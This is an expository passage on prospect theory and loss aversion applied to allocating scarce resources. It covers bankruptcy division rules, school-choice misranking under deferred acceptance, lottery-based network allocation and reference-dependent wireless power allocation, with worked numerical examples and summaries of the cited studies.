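Field data suggest that past experience also affects the reference point. O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe a 2017 study of unemployed people in Hungary by DellaVigna and others. A reference point equal to average recent income better explained how quickly people found work than one based on rational expectations of income. In another 2017 study, of New York taxi drivers, recent earnings affected the decision to stop work more than earnings from earlier in the shift did, as if drivers had already absorbed the earlier earnings into their reference point.

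### Claims on a scarce resource

Expectations are especially likely to matter when people have claims that an authority cannot meet in full. In a bankruptcy problem, an arbitrator divides a fixed amount among claimants whose claims total more than that amount. Gallice (2018) shows in *Bankruptcy Problems with Reference-Dependent Preferences* that the best division depends on what the claimants compare their awards with.

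Suppose a bankrupt firm owes Ana £60 and Ben £90 but has only £100 left. The arbitrator could use one of these rules:

- Proportional: divide the money in proportion to the claims.
- Equal awards: give everyone the same, but nobody more than their claim.
- Equal losses: leave everyone short by the same amount, but give nobody less than zero.
- Small claims first: pay claims in full, starting with the smallest, until the money runs out.

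In one of Gallice's examples, a claimant's utility is the award plus √g if the award exceeds the reference point by g, or the award minus 3√l if it falls short by l. The table shows the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities for four reference points. A claimant's minimal right is what would be left if everyone else received their full claim, which here is £10 for Ana and £40 for Ben.

| Rule | Awards to Ana and Ben | Reference point: claims | Nothing | Minimal rights | Proportional awards |
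|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | £40, £60 | 70.15 | 114.07 | 109.95 | 100.00 |
| Equal awards | £50, £50 | 71.54 | 114.14 | 109.49 | 93.68 |
| Equal losses | £35, £65 | 70.00 | 113.98 | 110.00 | 95.53 |
| Small claims first | £60, £40 | 78.79 | 114.07 | 107.07 | 91.06 |

A different rule has the highest total in each column. When claimants measure gains and losses from their claims, the arbitrator must impose losses totalling £50. Diminishing sensitivity makes one loss of £50 less painful than two smaller losses that add up to £50, so the small-claims-first rule has the highest total. When claimants measure from zero or from their minimal rights, every claimant can have a gain, and the best rule spreads the gains evenly.

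These recommendations depend on the curvature of the value function. With the two-part linear form, all four rules would tie in each of the first three reference-point columns, because total gains or losses are the same under every rule. The case for concentrating losses on one claimant is particularly weak, since experiments on riskless choice have found little support for diminishing sensitivity to losses. The small-claims-first rule can also treat two people with identical claims very differently, because only a random draw decides who comes first.

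In the last column, Ana and Ben expect the proportional rule, and any departure disappoints one of them more than it pleases the other. Gallice concludes that the total is always highest under the rule claimants expect, so an arbitrator should announce the rule in advance and keep to it. The conclusion about the total is correct for two claimants, and for any number under the two-part linear form, but it can fail when there are many claimants and sensitivity diminishes.

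For example, suppose 17 creditors each claim £40 and expect £20 from a fund of £340. Taking £16 from one creditor reduces total gain-loss utility by 3 × 4 = 12, and giving £1 to each of the other 16 increases it by 16 × 1 = 16. The total rises by 4, although no creditor now receives the expected £20. Under Gallice's function, a loss always outweighs an equal gain, but many small gains can together outweigh a loss.

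The table also shows how much expectations alone change the score. Equal awards score 71.54 if Ana and Ben expected their full claims and 114.14 if they expected nothing. An arbitrator could raise the score more by persuading claimants to expect nothing than by choosing the best rule.

### Limits on the choice of reference point

If Carla is content to stay in B, a modeller can say that her reference point is her current flat, and if she complains, that it is A. A model that allows either explanation after the event makes no prediction about her. Heffetz and List call prospect theory "practically unfalsifiable" without an account of what determines the reference point, and Blow and Crawford's result about freely chosen reference points makes this problem precise for purchases.

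Koszegi and Rabin's theory reduces the modeller's freedom to choose the reference point, because the modeller can work out people's expectations from the options available. The modeller must still decide how far back "recent" expectations go and which things people compare separately. Koszegi and Rabin suggest that a diner who expected one Chinese dish and gets another may feel no loss, but would feel one if given an Italian meal instead.

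Predictions also depend on which equilibrium is used. With a 90 per cent chance that a swap is blocked, a loss-averse mug owner swaps for a pen worth more than 1.5 times the mug under one notion and more than 19 times under another. O'Donoghue and Sprenger explain that the timing of the decision should determine which to use. Choice-acclimating equilibrium suits people who commit long before the outcome, and personal equilibrium suits those who plan early but choose late. When a choice comes as a surprise, people's reference point should be whatever they expected beforehand. Researchers often use choice-acclimating equilibrium because it is easier to solve, even where the timing does not fit.

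The best protection is evidence about the reference point that is independent of the choices the model has to explain. Experiments can change expectations without changing endowments, and Campos-Mercade and colleagues used reactions to one pair of objects to predict choices between another pair. A housing authority can ask tenants which flat they expect before it announces an assignment. It can then calculate satisfaction using first the current flat and then the expected flat as the reference point, and check which better predicts who complains or refuses to move.

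## Assignments that depend on chance

Some authorities draw lots for scarce flats or school places. Others ask people to rank the options before anyone knows which ones they can get. The earlier proof that gain-loss utility leaves rankings unchanged does not cover these cases, because it assumes that each agent receives one outcome for certain. When agents face risk, the size of each gain and loss matters as well as the order of the outcomes.

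### Small bets and large ones

Rabin proved that if an expected-utility agent with concave utility refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, it must also refuse any even chance of losing $1,000, however large the possible gain.

- Gains: because the agent refuses the bet, the next $110 adds at most r. It would still refuse after winning that $110, so the following $110 adds at most 10/11 as much, and so on. However large the prize, it adds at most r(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11r.
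- Losses: each $200 lost costs at least 1.1 times as much utility as the $200 before it. The first $200 costs at least 2r, so $1,000 costs at least 2r(1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2r.

No prize can make up for the loss, since 12.2 exceeds 11.

The argument relies on a single utility curve tied to total wealth. An agent whose value function has a corner at its current wealth can refuse the small bet and still accept much larger ones, because the corner moves with the agent's wealth.

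O'Donoghue and Sprenger recount a related story from 1963, in which Paul Samuelson offered a lunch colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. Samuelson proved that these choices are inconsistent with expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single bet at any wealth he might reach during the series. A loss-averse agent with k above 2 can make both choices if it considers only the combined result of the series, because the chance of losing money over 100 bets is less than 1 in 2,000. If it counted each bet as a separate gain or loss, it would refuse the series too.

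The axioms of expected utility leave open what counts as an outcome, so its defenders can let utility depend on income from the bet. Refusing the small bet at every wealth level then implies only that the utility curve bends sharply near zero income, and the curve can be almost straight elsewhere. This avoids Rabin's conclusion and keeps the expectation rule, but it gives up the assumption that only final holdings matter. The resulting curve is also essentially the two-part linear function with a rounded corner.

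### Risk when an agent faces a loss

Suppose Ben's employer has to reduce his £200 bonus. Ben can accept a cut of £50, or toss a coin and lose either £100 or nothing. With the 1992 value function and unweighted probabilities, the options are worth

sure cut: −2.25 × 50^0.88 = −70.4
coin toss: ½ × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) = −64.7

so Ben prefers to toss the coin. A concave utility of final holdings always favours the sure cut. If Ben's utility is the square root of the bonus he keeps, for example, the sure cut gives 12.25 and the coin toss averages 12.07.

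As in the bonus problems, the choice comes from diminishing sensitivity, not loss aversion. The preference is slight, because the coin toss is as bad as a certain loss of about £45.50. With the two-part linear function, he would be indifferent.

Loss aversion matters more when a risk can leave the agent on either side of its reference point. The table shows the gain an agent needs before it will accept an even chance of losing £100, again with the 1992 value function and unweighted probabilities.

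| Agent's position before the bet | Gain needed |
|---|---|
| £200 below the reference point | £94 |
| at the reference point | £251 |
| £100 above | £120 |
| £200 above | £107 |

The agent is most cautious at the reference point and close to risk-neutral elsewhere. *A Prospect Theory Model of Resource Allocation*, published in *Decision Analysis* in 2009, reaches a similar conclusion about firms that divide resources among risky projects, which are most averse to risk near their reference points. The allocation depends mostly on loss aversion and the position of the reference point, and less on the curvature of the value function.

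*Spectrum Investment under Uncertainty* (Yu, Cheung and Huang, 2016) models a mobile operator that can lease radio spectrum at a known price or search for unused spectrum, which is cheaper but may yield little. The paper describes an operator with a higher reference point as more risk-seeking, a common rule of thumb that holds when the higher reference point turns likely gains into losses. But if an operator is £200 above its reference point and the reference point rises by £200, the gain it needs to accept a gamble goes up from £107 to £251, so it becomes much more cautious.

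### Probability weights

Applying a decision weight to each outcome separately, as in the 1979 version of prospect theory, can produce absurd valuations. The weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gains in 1992 is

w(p) = pᵞ / (pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61

| Probability p | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w(p) | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

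A lottery could offer ten equally likely prizes, all slightly different and all just under £100. If each prize had a weight of 0.19, the weights would add up to about 1.9, and an agent would prefer the lottery to a certain £100 even though the lottery always pays less.

Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, prevents this by applying w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The weight on a gain is w(chance of getting this much or more) minus w(chance of getting more). Suppose a lottery pays £100 with a 10 per cent chance, £50 with a 40 per cent chance and otherwise nothing. With w(0.1) = 0.19 and w(0.5) = 0.42, the weights are 0.19 on £100, 0.42 − 0.19 = 0.23 on £50 and 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 on nothing. They add up to 1, and the weight on £100 is almost twice its probability. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome.

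These weights can cancel the taste for risk in losses. *Goal-Oriented Semantic Resource Allocation with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (Vaidanis, Stavrou and Kountouris, 2025) states that an agent dividing a budget among risky sources should always concentrate it on one source when it faces losses and spread it evenly when it faces gains. The curvature of the value function supports the advice about losses, but that advice can fail when losses are rare. Suppose an agent can put £100 into one venture or £50 into each of two independent ventures. Each venture has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything put into it. With the 1992 value function and the weighting function above, concentrating is worth −7.2 and splitting is worth −5.9. The agent splits the money because it overweights the 1 per cent chance of losing the full £100.

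### Lotteries for things that could be shared

Authorities often use lotteries because they cannot divide a flat or a school place. Probability weighting gives a reason to use a lottery even when equal shares are possible. In *Optimal Resource Allocation over Networks via Lottery-Based Mechanisms*, Phade and Anantharam (2018) study how to divide network capacity among users and look for the lottery with the highest total utility, measured before the draw.

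In one example, ten users share 10 units of capacity, and each values x units at x^0.88. The best fixed allocation gives everyone 1 unit, for a total utility of 10. A random draw can instead give one user 9.79 units and the others about 0.02 each. Each user has a 10 per cent chance of winning but gives it a weight of 0.19, so the users' utilities before the draw total 14.17.

Under the standard model with concave utility, such a draw is never better than a fixed division. Each user would be at least as happy to receive their average share from the draw for certain, and the network can always deliver those averages because an average of feasible divisions is also feasible. Without the weights, the draw in the example has a total utility of only 7.78. The total is also 7.78 after the draw, whoever wins, so the improvement over equal shares lasts only until the users learn the result.

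Phade and Anantharam set every user's reference point to zero, so nobody can experience a loss and loss aversion has no effect. The result can change if each user already holds 1 unit and measures gains and losses from there. The lottery's winner then gains 8.79 units and each of the others loses 0.98. With a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 2.25 and the same weighting function for losses as for gains, the total is −3.1, compared with 0 for leaving the shares unchanged. Whatever the size of the prize, a draw with one winner and nine equal losers beats equal shares only if λ is below about 1.81. The pooled estimates of λ range from 1.31 to 1.955, on both sides of that threshold.

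Phade and Anantharam represent a lottery as a list of equally likely allocations. To find the best lottery, the designer has to decide which users do well in the same allocations and how much each user gets. Once the first question is settled, the second is a convex problem, and market prices exist at which users choose the optimal amounts on their own. But the full problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

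### Ranking a school you will probably not get

Chance also affects mechanisms without a random draw, because people submit their rankings without knowing how others will rank. In deferred acceptance, a common way of assigning school places, each applicant first applies to their top-ranked school. Schools provisionally keep the applicants with the highest priority and reject the rest, who apply to their next choice and may displace someone there. The places become final when the rejections stop. In the standard model, this mechanism is strategy-proof for applicants, as TTC is for owners.

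Suppose Farid has a 10 per cent chance of getting into a school worth 10 to him and is otherwise sure of one worth 6. Ranking them truthfully cannot leave him with less than 6, and his expected intrinsic utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Let η = 1 and λ = 3, and let his reference point be the lottery he chooses by submitting his list, as in choice-acclimating equilibrium. His gain-loss utility then has two parts:

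- If he gets the better school, he gains 4 over the other outcome, which he thought 90 per cent likely. On average this adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.36.
- If he gets the other school, he loses 4 against an outcome he thought 10 per cent likely. Losses count three times as much, so this subtracts 3 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.08.

The total is 6.4 + 0.36 − 1.08 = 5.68. If he leaves the better school off his list, he gets 6 for certain and has nothing to regret, so he leaves it off.

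Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, give the general formula. Let the schools be numbered from best to worst, with values v₁ > v₂ > … and admission probabilities f₁, f₂, … under a given list. Then

U = Σ fₛvₛ − Λ Σ fₛfᵣ(vₛ − vᵣ), with Λ = η(λ − 1)

where the second sum runs over every pair of schools in which s is better than r. The second term is the cost of uncertainty. When an applicant has one better school and a sure alternative, as Farid does, listing the better school pays only if the chance of admission is at least 1 − 1/Λ. Farid's Λ is 2, so he needs a chance of 50 per cent. It makes no difference how good the school is, because a more attractive school would also be more painful to miss.

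An applicant whose Λ is at most 1 always ranks truthfully. A buyer's or seller's price depends only on k and v, but an applicant's ranking also depends on η, because Λ equals (k − 1)(1 + η). For example, of two applicants with k = 1.5, one with η = 0.5 has Λ = 0.75 and always ranks truthfully, while one with η = 2 has Λ = 1.5 and leaves off any better school that offers less than a one-in-three chance.

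The same reasoning applies to TTC when tenants do not know how others will rank the flats. If Ben values his own flat at 6 and has a 10 per cent chance of getting one worth 10, he may rank his own flat first. He then points to himself and keeps his flat, so a tenant who could have swapped with him also misses the exchange. TTC guarantees efficiency with respect to the rankings that tenants submit, which may no longer be their true ones.

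### Which misrankings the theory allows

Meisner and von Wangenheim prove that loss aversion can justify only certain lists. The schools an applicant truly prefers to the one listed first must appear in reverse order of preference, and the schools the applicant likes less than that one must appear in their true order. With four schools, numbered from most to least preferred, only 8 of the 24 possible lists meet both conditions. The list 3, 2, 1, 4 does, but 1, 3, 2, 4 does not, because an applicant willing to give up some chance of school 2 to make school 3 more likely would gain even more by giving up some chance of school 1, which removes a larger possible disappointment.

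An applicant who misranks therefore never puts the true favourite first. A loss-averse applicant also should not leave out a desirable school while listing a better one. Meisner and von Wangenheim also prove two limits for Λ above 1, leaving aside cases in which admission to the favourite school rules out admission to another. Truthful ranking is best if the chance of admission to the favourite exceeds 1 − 1/Λ, and it is not best if the chance is less than half that value. With Λ = 2, the limits are 50 and 25 per cent. Between them, whether truthful ranking is best depends on the other schools.

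Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, independently reached the same basic idea with a different model, in which people react to news. Applicants who start by expecting nothing feel a gain when they submit a list that raises their hopes, and a further gain or loss when the result arrives. This first gain makes them more willing to take a chance. If the options are sums of money, the model predicts deliberate misranking only for λ above 3.

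But their main version treats each school as a separate good, because a school shapes a person's friends, home and career. Getting into the better school then also means losing the life the applicant had expected at the other one. This creates an endowment effect for schools and makes misranking more likely. With η = 1, the table shows how large λ must be for Farid to give up his 10 per cent chance.

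| Model | Misranks if λ exceeds | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|
| News, each school a separate good | 1.56 | 1.28 |
| Meisner and von Wangenheim, one scale | 2.11 | 1.56 |
| News, one scale | 3.22 | 2.11 |

Farid gives up the better school only in the first model if k is 1.31, the lowest pooled estimate, and in the first two if k is 1.955, the highest. The prediction therefore depends as much on what applicants compare, and when they feel the gains or losses, as on how loss-averse they are.

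### Evidence from experiments and admissions

Both research groups tested their models on an experiment that the economist Shengwu Li published in 2017. Seventy-two participants, in groups of four, played ten rounds. In each round they ranked four money prizes of up to $1.25. Each participant knew their own priority score, from 1 to 10. The participant with the highest score received the prize they had ranked first, the next received whichever remaining prize they had ranked highest, and so on. Since everyone prefers more money to less, any order other than largest to smallest was a misranking.

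The table shows how often participants submitted three of the lists.

| Priority score | True order | Two best prizes swapped | Complete reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1% | 18% |
| 5 | 55% | 12% | 2% |
| 8 | 86% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 91% | 1% | 0% |
| All scores | 71% | 5% | 5% |

Meisner and von Wangenheim's theorem allows the form of 87.5 per cent of the lists. Most of these were truthful, so the misrankings are a better test. About 57 per cent of the misrankings had the required form, compared with the 30 per cent expected if participants had chosen at random among the 23 wrong orders. The theorem therefore describes a real pattern, but more than four in ten misrankings contradict it.

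Dreyfuss and colleagues estimated a model in which participants may also make errors, with more harmful errors being less likely. The best-fitting λ was 1.98, and the data were more than ten million times as likely under this value as under λ = 1. A separate one-round experiment with prizes twelve times as large gave an estimate of 2.18. However, a λ of 2 is below the level at which the model predicts deliberate misranking for money. For a typical participant, misranking is therefore still an error, though loss aversion makes it less harmful and so more likely.

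Deliberate misranking requires people to differ in λ. Among the 44 participants who misranked at least once, Dreyfuss and colleagues estimated a normal distribution of λ with a mean of 2.71 and a standard deviation of 2.51. That distribution would put about 45 per cent of them above 3. It would also put a quarter below 1, which suggests the normal curve is only a rough description.

Carelessness when little is at stake would also produce more misranking at low scores, but it does not explain which mistakes participants made. At high scores, swapping the two worst prizes is the mistake that loses the least, and participants almost never made it. Ranking the worst prize first always loses the most, yet it was among the most common mistakes at low scores. Dreyfuss and colleagues also simulated three kinds of random error, 10,000 times each, and none of the simulations supported loss aversion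 as strongly as the real data did.

Field data show that when a university offers the same course with and without a scholarship, some applicants rank the unfunded place higher or leave out the funded one. Dreyfuss and colleagues report that in Israel, Hungary and Australia, 19 to 35 per cent of lists that included a course with funding contained such a misranking. In Hungary, 12 to 19 per cent of these misrankings cost the applicant money, about $3,000 to $3,500 on average. When a reform there made funding harder to get, more applicants passed it up. This is evidence that low chances cause misranking, and that weaker students misunderstanding the rules is not the only cause.

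Applicants may have other reasons for misranking a scholarship or leaving it out. Some may think they have no chance of getting it, or wish to leave the money for someone needier. Others may believe that ranking a place higher improves their chance of getting it, as it does in some other mechanisms, though this would not explain why they leave a scholarship out altogether. Dreyfuss and colleagues suggest a test that could separate loss aversion from errors that become more common as the expected loss from them shrinks. If a scholarship became larger but less likely, with the same expected value, only loss aversion would predict more misranking.

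### Choosing among offers in hand

Li instead attributed the misrankings to people failing to see that truthful ranking is always best. When he let participants pick a prize in turn rather than submit lists, the share of games with a wrong outcome fell from 36 to 7 per cent. But loss aversion also predicts this improvement, because someone picking from the remaining prizes faces no uncertainty.

Meisner and von Wangenheim describe a case in which the two explanations predict different choices. A student can accept one school immediately or ask for a better one. The chance of getting the better school is small, but a student who is refused still gets the first. Asking can never lead to a worse school, so even someone who reasons poorly should see that asking is the better choice. A sufficiently loss-averse student would still accept the first school, for the same reason as Farid.

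Their model also predicts who loses places. Suppose two students compete for one place at an elite school, and the one with the higher score wins. Each score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With Λ = 2, a student applies only if their score is at least 0.5, so in a quarter of cases neither applies and the place stays empty. If some students fear disappointment more than others, a confident student can take a place from a better-qualified one who was too afraid to apply. Students who expect discrimination can lose places in the same way, whether or not the school discriminates. An authority therefore cannot conclude from a group's rankings that its members do not want the school.

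Meisner and von Wangenheim prove that if deferred acceptance fails to elicit true rankings, no other mechanism that collects preferences only once can guarantee the intended assignment. A multi-step mechanism can do better because it can resolve some of the uncertainty before people choose.

*Deferred Acceptance with News Utility* (Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues, 2022) tested four versions of deferred acceptance on 500 participants, a mix of Cornell students and applicants to Israeli graduate programmes in psychology. The versions differed in whether students applied to schools or schools made offers to students, and in whether students submitted a list in advance or decided at each step. Every participant faced ten problems, each with five schools worth different amounts of money. The theory predicts truthful behaviour for every λ only in the version where schools make offers step by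 step and students keep the best offer so far. The table shows the share of choices that did not follow the true order.

| Chances at the best schools | Predicted, other three versions | Observed, other three versions | Observed, offers step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 24–31% | 33–48% | 19% |
| medium | 12–24% | 30–37% | 16% |
| high | 0% | 19–22% | 16% |

Dreyfuss and colleagues took the distribution of λ from earlier research, so they could not adjust it to fit their results. The pattern supports loss aversion, and the misrankings that the model predicted were also the common ones. But 16 to 22 per cent of choices departed from the true order even where the model predicted none would, and confusion or carelessness probably explains many of these.

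Other experiments suggest that applying in steps encourages truthful choices for reasons besides loss aversion. In Pais, Vorsatz and Klijn's *Static versus dynamic deferred acceptance in school choice*, students who applied to one school at a time followed their true preferences slightly more often than those who submitted a list. *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance* (2019) also found this kind of application more truthful, and linked the result to the feedback students received between applications. Students who apply this way still risk rejection, and Dreyfuss and colleagues' model does not predict that it removes the incentive to avoid popular schools. An authority that wants truthful choices from loss-averse applicants should, where it can, let them choose among offers they already hold.

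## Adding up satisfaction, and whether the score measures it

Top trading cycles and deferred acceptance need only each agent's ranking, but a planner who wants the highest total satisfaction also needs to know how much each agent would gain. Suppose flat A becomes vacant and both Ben and Carla want to move into it. Giving it to either one is Pareto efficient, so the planner has to compare Ben's gain in satisfaction with Carla's.

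### A common scale

Suppose the move would raise Ben's utility by 0.5 and Carla's by 0.3, from 0.7 to 1. The sum is higher if Ben gets the flat. But doubling all of Carla's utilities would describe her choices between lotteries equally well. On that scale her utility rises from 1.4 to 2, and the sum is higher if she gets the flat. We can't tell from the tenants' choices which scale is right, because each tenant chooses only among their own outcomes.

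Prospect theory sets the zero of each agent's scale at that agent's reference point but does not fix the scale's unit. Knowing λ does not help, because λ relates Carla's losses to her own gains, and the planner needs to compare her losses with Ben's gains. The planner can use money as a common unit, as in the formulas for WTA and WTP, where a pound has an intrinsic value of 1 for everyone. This treats a pound as equally valuable to a rich tenant and a poor one.

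Satpathy and colleagues, whose ReACT-TTC aims for a high total score, instead divide each driver's gain by the largest gain open to that driver. They do this to make drivers comparable, but it can give a small improvement as much weight as a large one. Suppose charger X is the first choice of both Dina and Emil. It would save Dina 2 minutes compared with her own charger, which is her second choice. It would save Emil 40 minutes. His second choice, Y, would save him 1 minute, and his own charger is his third choice. With α = 1, the totals are:

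| Assignment | Minutes saved | Total score from ranks | Total score from minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina gets X, Emil gets Y | 3 | 1.5 | 1.025 |
| Emil gets X, Dina stays | 40 | 1 | 1 |

Both scores are higher for saving 3 minutes than for saving 40. Using minutes instead of ranks does not change the order, because a minute counts for less when a driver has more room for improvement. A minute adds 1/2 to the total if Dina saves it and only 1/40 if Emil does.

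Dividing by each driver's largest gain has the advantage that no driver can add more than 1 to the total, so nobody gains influence by claiming to care more than others do. But it also makes the score depend on options that a driver never receives. If a charger that would save Emil 80 minutes came within his range and another driver took it, his score for X would fall from 1 to 0.5, although X would still save him 40 minutes.

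### Moving one unit and cutting four

Even with a common scale, adding up gains and losses can have consequences that a planner may not want. Suppose Ana holds 90 units of a resource and Ben holds 10, and both measure gains and losses from these amounts. With the two-part linear function, moving one unit from Ana to Ben adds 1 to his satisfaction and subtracts λ from hers. The sum changes by 1 − λ, so it falls whenever λ exceeds 1.

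This calculation does not depend on how much each person holds. The sum would also fall if Ana held 99 units and Ben held 1, or if Ben held the 90 instead. A planner who maximises the sum will therefore leave any starting assignment in place, however unequal. Diminishing sensitivity allows exceptions, as with the 17 creditors, but under the 1992 value function, taking units from Ana to give one to each member of a group raises the sum only if the group has at least 861 members.

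Intrinsic utility weakens this bias towards the starting assignment. Suppose intrinsic utility is the logarithm of the amount held, so that a unit matters more to someone who has little. The planner in the standard model would move units until Ana and Ben held 50 each. With Koszegi and Rabin's formula, η = 1 and λ = 2, a transfer raises the sum only while Ana holds more than k = 1.5 times as much as Ben. The planner would then stop at 60 and 40 if Ana and Ben started with 90 and 10, and would move nothing if they started with 55 and 45.

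The choice of reference point can also reverse the result. If Ana and Ben both measure gains and losses from an equal share of 50, moving a unit from Ana to Ben reduces her gain by 1 and his loss by 1. Total satisfaction then rises by λ − 1, so loss aversion favours equality.

Now suppose the planner has to take a total of four units from Ana and Ben. The table compares the 1992 value function, applied to the change in each person's holdings, with the sum of the square roots of their final holdings, which a standard planner would use.

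| Cut to Ana, cut to Ben | 1992 value function | Square roots, both start with 10 | Square roots, Ana starts with 12 and Ben with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | −7.62 | 5.612 | 5.657 |
| 3, 1 | −8.17 | 5.646 | 5.646 |
| 2, 2 | −8.28 | 5.657 | 5.612 |
| 1, 3 | −8.17 | 5.646 | 5.553 |
| 0, 4 | −7.62 | 5.612 | 5.464 |

The standard planner splits the cut when Ana and Ben start equal and takes all four units from Ana when she starts with more, which leaves each of them with 8. With the 1992 function, total satisfaction is highest when one person takes the whole cut, and it is the same whichever person that is, even if Ben starts with less. As with the bankrupt firm, the cause is diminishing sensitivity, not loss aversion.

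O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe a related 1999 model by Bowman and others, in which diminishing sensitivity makes a person facing a drop in income prefer one deep cut in spending to several shallow ones. They report evidence that people respond differently to bad and good news about income, as the model predicts. Someone who takes one bad month instead of two mediocre ones both bears the loss and enjoys the relief, but if a planner puts the whole cut on Ana, the relief goes to Ben. The two might agree to toss a coin for the cut, since people with this value function seek risk over losses, but their total satisfaction is just as high if the planner picks Ana without a toss.

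### A framework from communications engineering

Engineers face similar choices when a wireless network divides transmission power among its users. Vaidanis, Stavrou and Kountouris (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems*, separate four layers of the problem:

1. Physical reward: what a user gets from the power, such as a data rate.
2. User value: how much that rate is worth to the user, given a reference point.
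3. Aggregation: how the planner combines the users' values, for instance as a weighted sum.
4. The planner's attitude to risk: how the planner evaluates an uncertain total, for instance by expected utility or cumulative prospect theory.

Loss aversion can apply to each user's outcome (the second layer) or to the total (the fourth), with different results. Suppose one user loses a unit of value and another gains one. If only the planner is loss-averse, there is no loss to count because the total hasn't changed. If the users are loss-averse, the total falls by λ − 1. Without uncertainty, the fourth layer cannot affect the allocation, because any increasing function of the total is highest where the total is highest.

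Several standard fairness rules are special cases, obtained by adding up the following values of a rate r with equal weights:

| User value of r | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| r | highest total rate |
| log r | proportional fairness |
| (r¹⁻ᵃ − 1)/(1 − a) | α-fairness, with a as the parameter α |

Under proportional fairness, no reallocation can produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. The α-fair family includes the first two rules, at α = 0 and in the limit as α approaches 1, and gives more priority to the user with the lowest rate as α grows. None of these rules requires a reference point.

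The reference point that Vaidanis and colleagues add is a service target, such as the rate a video call requires. In an earlier paper from 2025, *Optimization for Semantic-Aware Resource Allocation under CPT-based Utilities*, they had described it as an expected or previously achieved level, which is closer to an endowment. With a target, a user who keeps what they had can still be in loss, so maximising the sum no longer preserves the starting assignment. Setting a target also doesn't guarantee that every user reaches it, so a planner who wants that has to impose it as a separate constraint.

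Vaidanis and colleagues compared six rules on eight simulated users with one fixed set of channels. Targets ranged from 1.75 for the user with the strongest channel to 0.65 for the one with the weakest. The score adds up each user's rate minus their target, with shortfalls counted double.

| Rule | Total rate | Lowest rate | Users below target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 9.87 | 0.54 | 2 | 0.71 |
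| Highest total rate | 10.38 | 0 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Proportional fairness | 9.63 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.60 |
| α-fairness, α = 2 | 9.16 | 0.77 | 3 | −0.20 |
| Highest total rate with all targets met | 9.74 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Highest score | 9.96 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |

Maximising the total rate leaves the three users with the weakest channels below target and gives one of them nothing. The α-fair rule achieves the highest minimum rate, but it leaves the three users with the strongest channels below target because their targets are the highest. A planner who judges fairness by shortfalls therefore depends heavily on whoever sets the targets.

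The last rule has the best score by construction, but it leaves the user with the weakest channel at 0.47, below the target of 0.65. Bringing this user up to the target would take too much power from the others. In these simulations, every user reaches the target only when a unit of rate below target counts about 2.5 times as much as a unit above it.

Finding the best allocation is much easier if the total is a concave function of the power each user receives, because any allocation that no small shift of power can improve is then the best one overall. A value function that is convex for losses can make the total non-concave, for the same reason that it favoured concentrating the cut on one person. However, each extra unit of power adds less to a user's data rate than the one before, which counteracts this convexity.

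Vaidanis and colleagues derive a condition for the second effect to win. Suppose users do not interfere with each other, and power P gives a rate of log₂(1 + gP), where g is the quality of the channel. The total is concave if each user's value function u satisfies

u″(r) ≤ 0.693 u′(r)

on both sides of the target and is at least as steep just below the target as just above it. The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The two-part linear function always passes, since its second derivative is zero. The 1992 value function does not. At a distance d below the target, its ratio of u″ to u′ is 0.12/d, which is too high when d is less than about 0.17. Loss aversion alone therefore does not make the problem hard, but strong diminishing sensitivity near the target can. If users interfere with each other, the total may not be concave even when this condition holds, and the algorithm that Vaidanis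 and colleagues propose may stop at an allocation that is not the best.

The planner's attitude to risk mattered little in another simulation with 300 possible channel conditions. The allocation that maximized expected utility reached 0.258, and the one chosen by cumulative prospect theory had an expected utility of 0.257. Splitting power equally gave 0.219.

### Predicted and felt losses

A network operator can choose value functions to suit its own aims, but a housing authority that claims to measure tenants' satisfaction needs functions that match how tenants feel. Most estimates of λ come from choices, and people choose according to how they expect to feel, which may differ from how they feel afterward.

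*Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) compared how people expect to feel about wins and losses with how they actually feel. In the first study, 54 people either played or watched a guessing game. The players received $5 and ended the game either $4 up or $4 down. The watchers predicted how they would have felt after the same result, and expected losing to change their happiness more than winning would. The players who lost were less unhappy than the watchers had predicted.

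However, the players who won were no happier than those who lost, so the experiment cannot show whether losses weigh more than gains. The stakes may have been too small to affect anyone's mood, or the sample of about 25 players too small to detect a difference.

In the second study, 51 students predicted how they would feel after a coin toss and then reported how they actually felt. Each received $5 and then either won another $5 or lost $3 on the toss. They predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. Those who won felt about as happy as they had predicted, but those who lost felt better than predicted. Kermer and colleagues found no evidence that losing affected the students more than winning.

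This result does not rule out loss aversion in feelings, because the gain was larger than the loss. With a two-part linear function, losing $3 hurts more than winning $5 pleases only if λ is above 5/3, or about 1.67. The students' predictions imply a λ above that, while their actual feelings are consistent with a λ of 1 but also with a λ of 1.5.

Some students also listed the thoughts they expected to have and the thoughts they later had. Among those who lost, 42 per cent had expected to think about the $2 they would still have, but 75 per cent did so. Sixty-three per cent had expected disappointment, but only 29 per cent reported it. The students may have moved their reference point. Someone who thinks "I still made $2" is comparing the result with what they had before the $5 gift, which makes it a gain.

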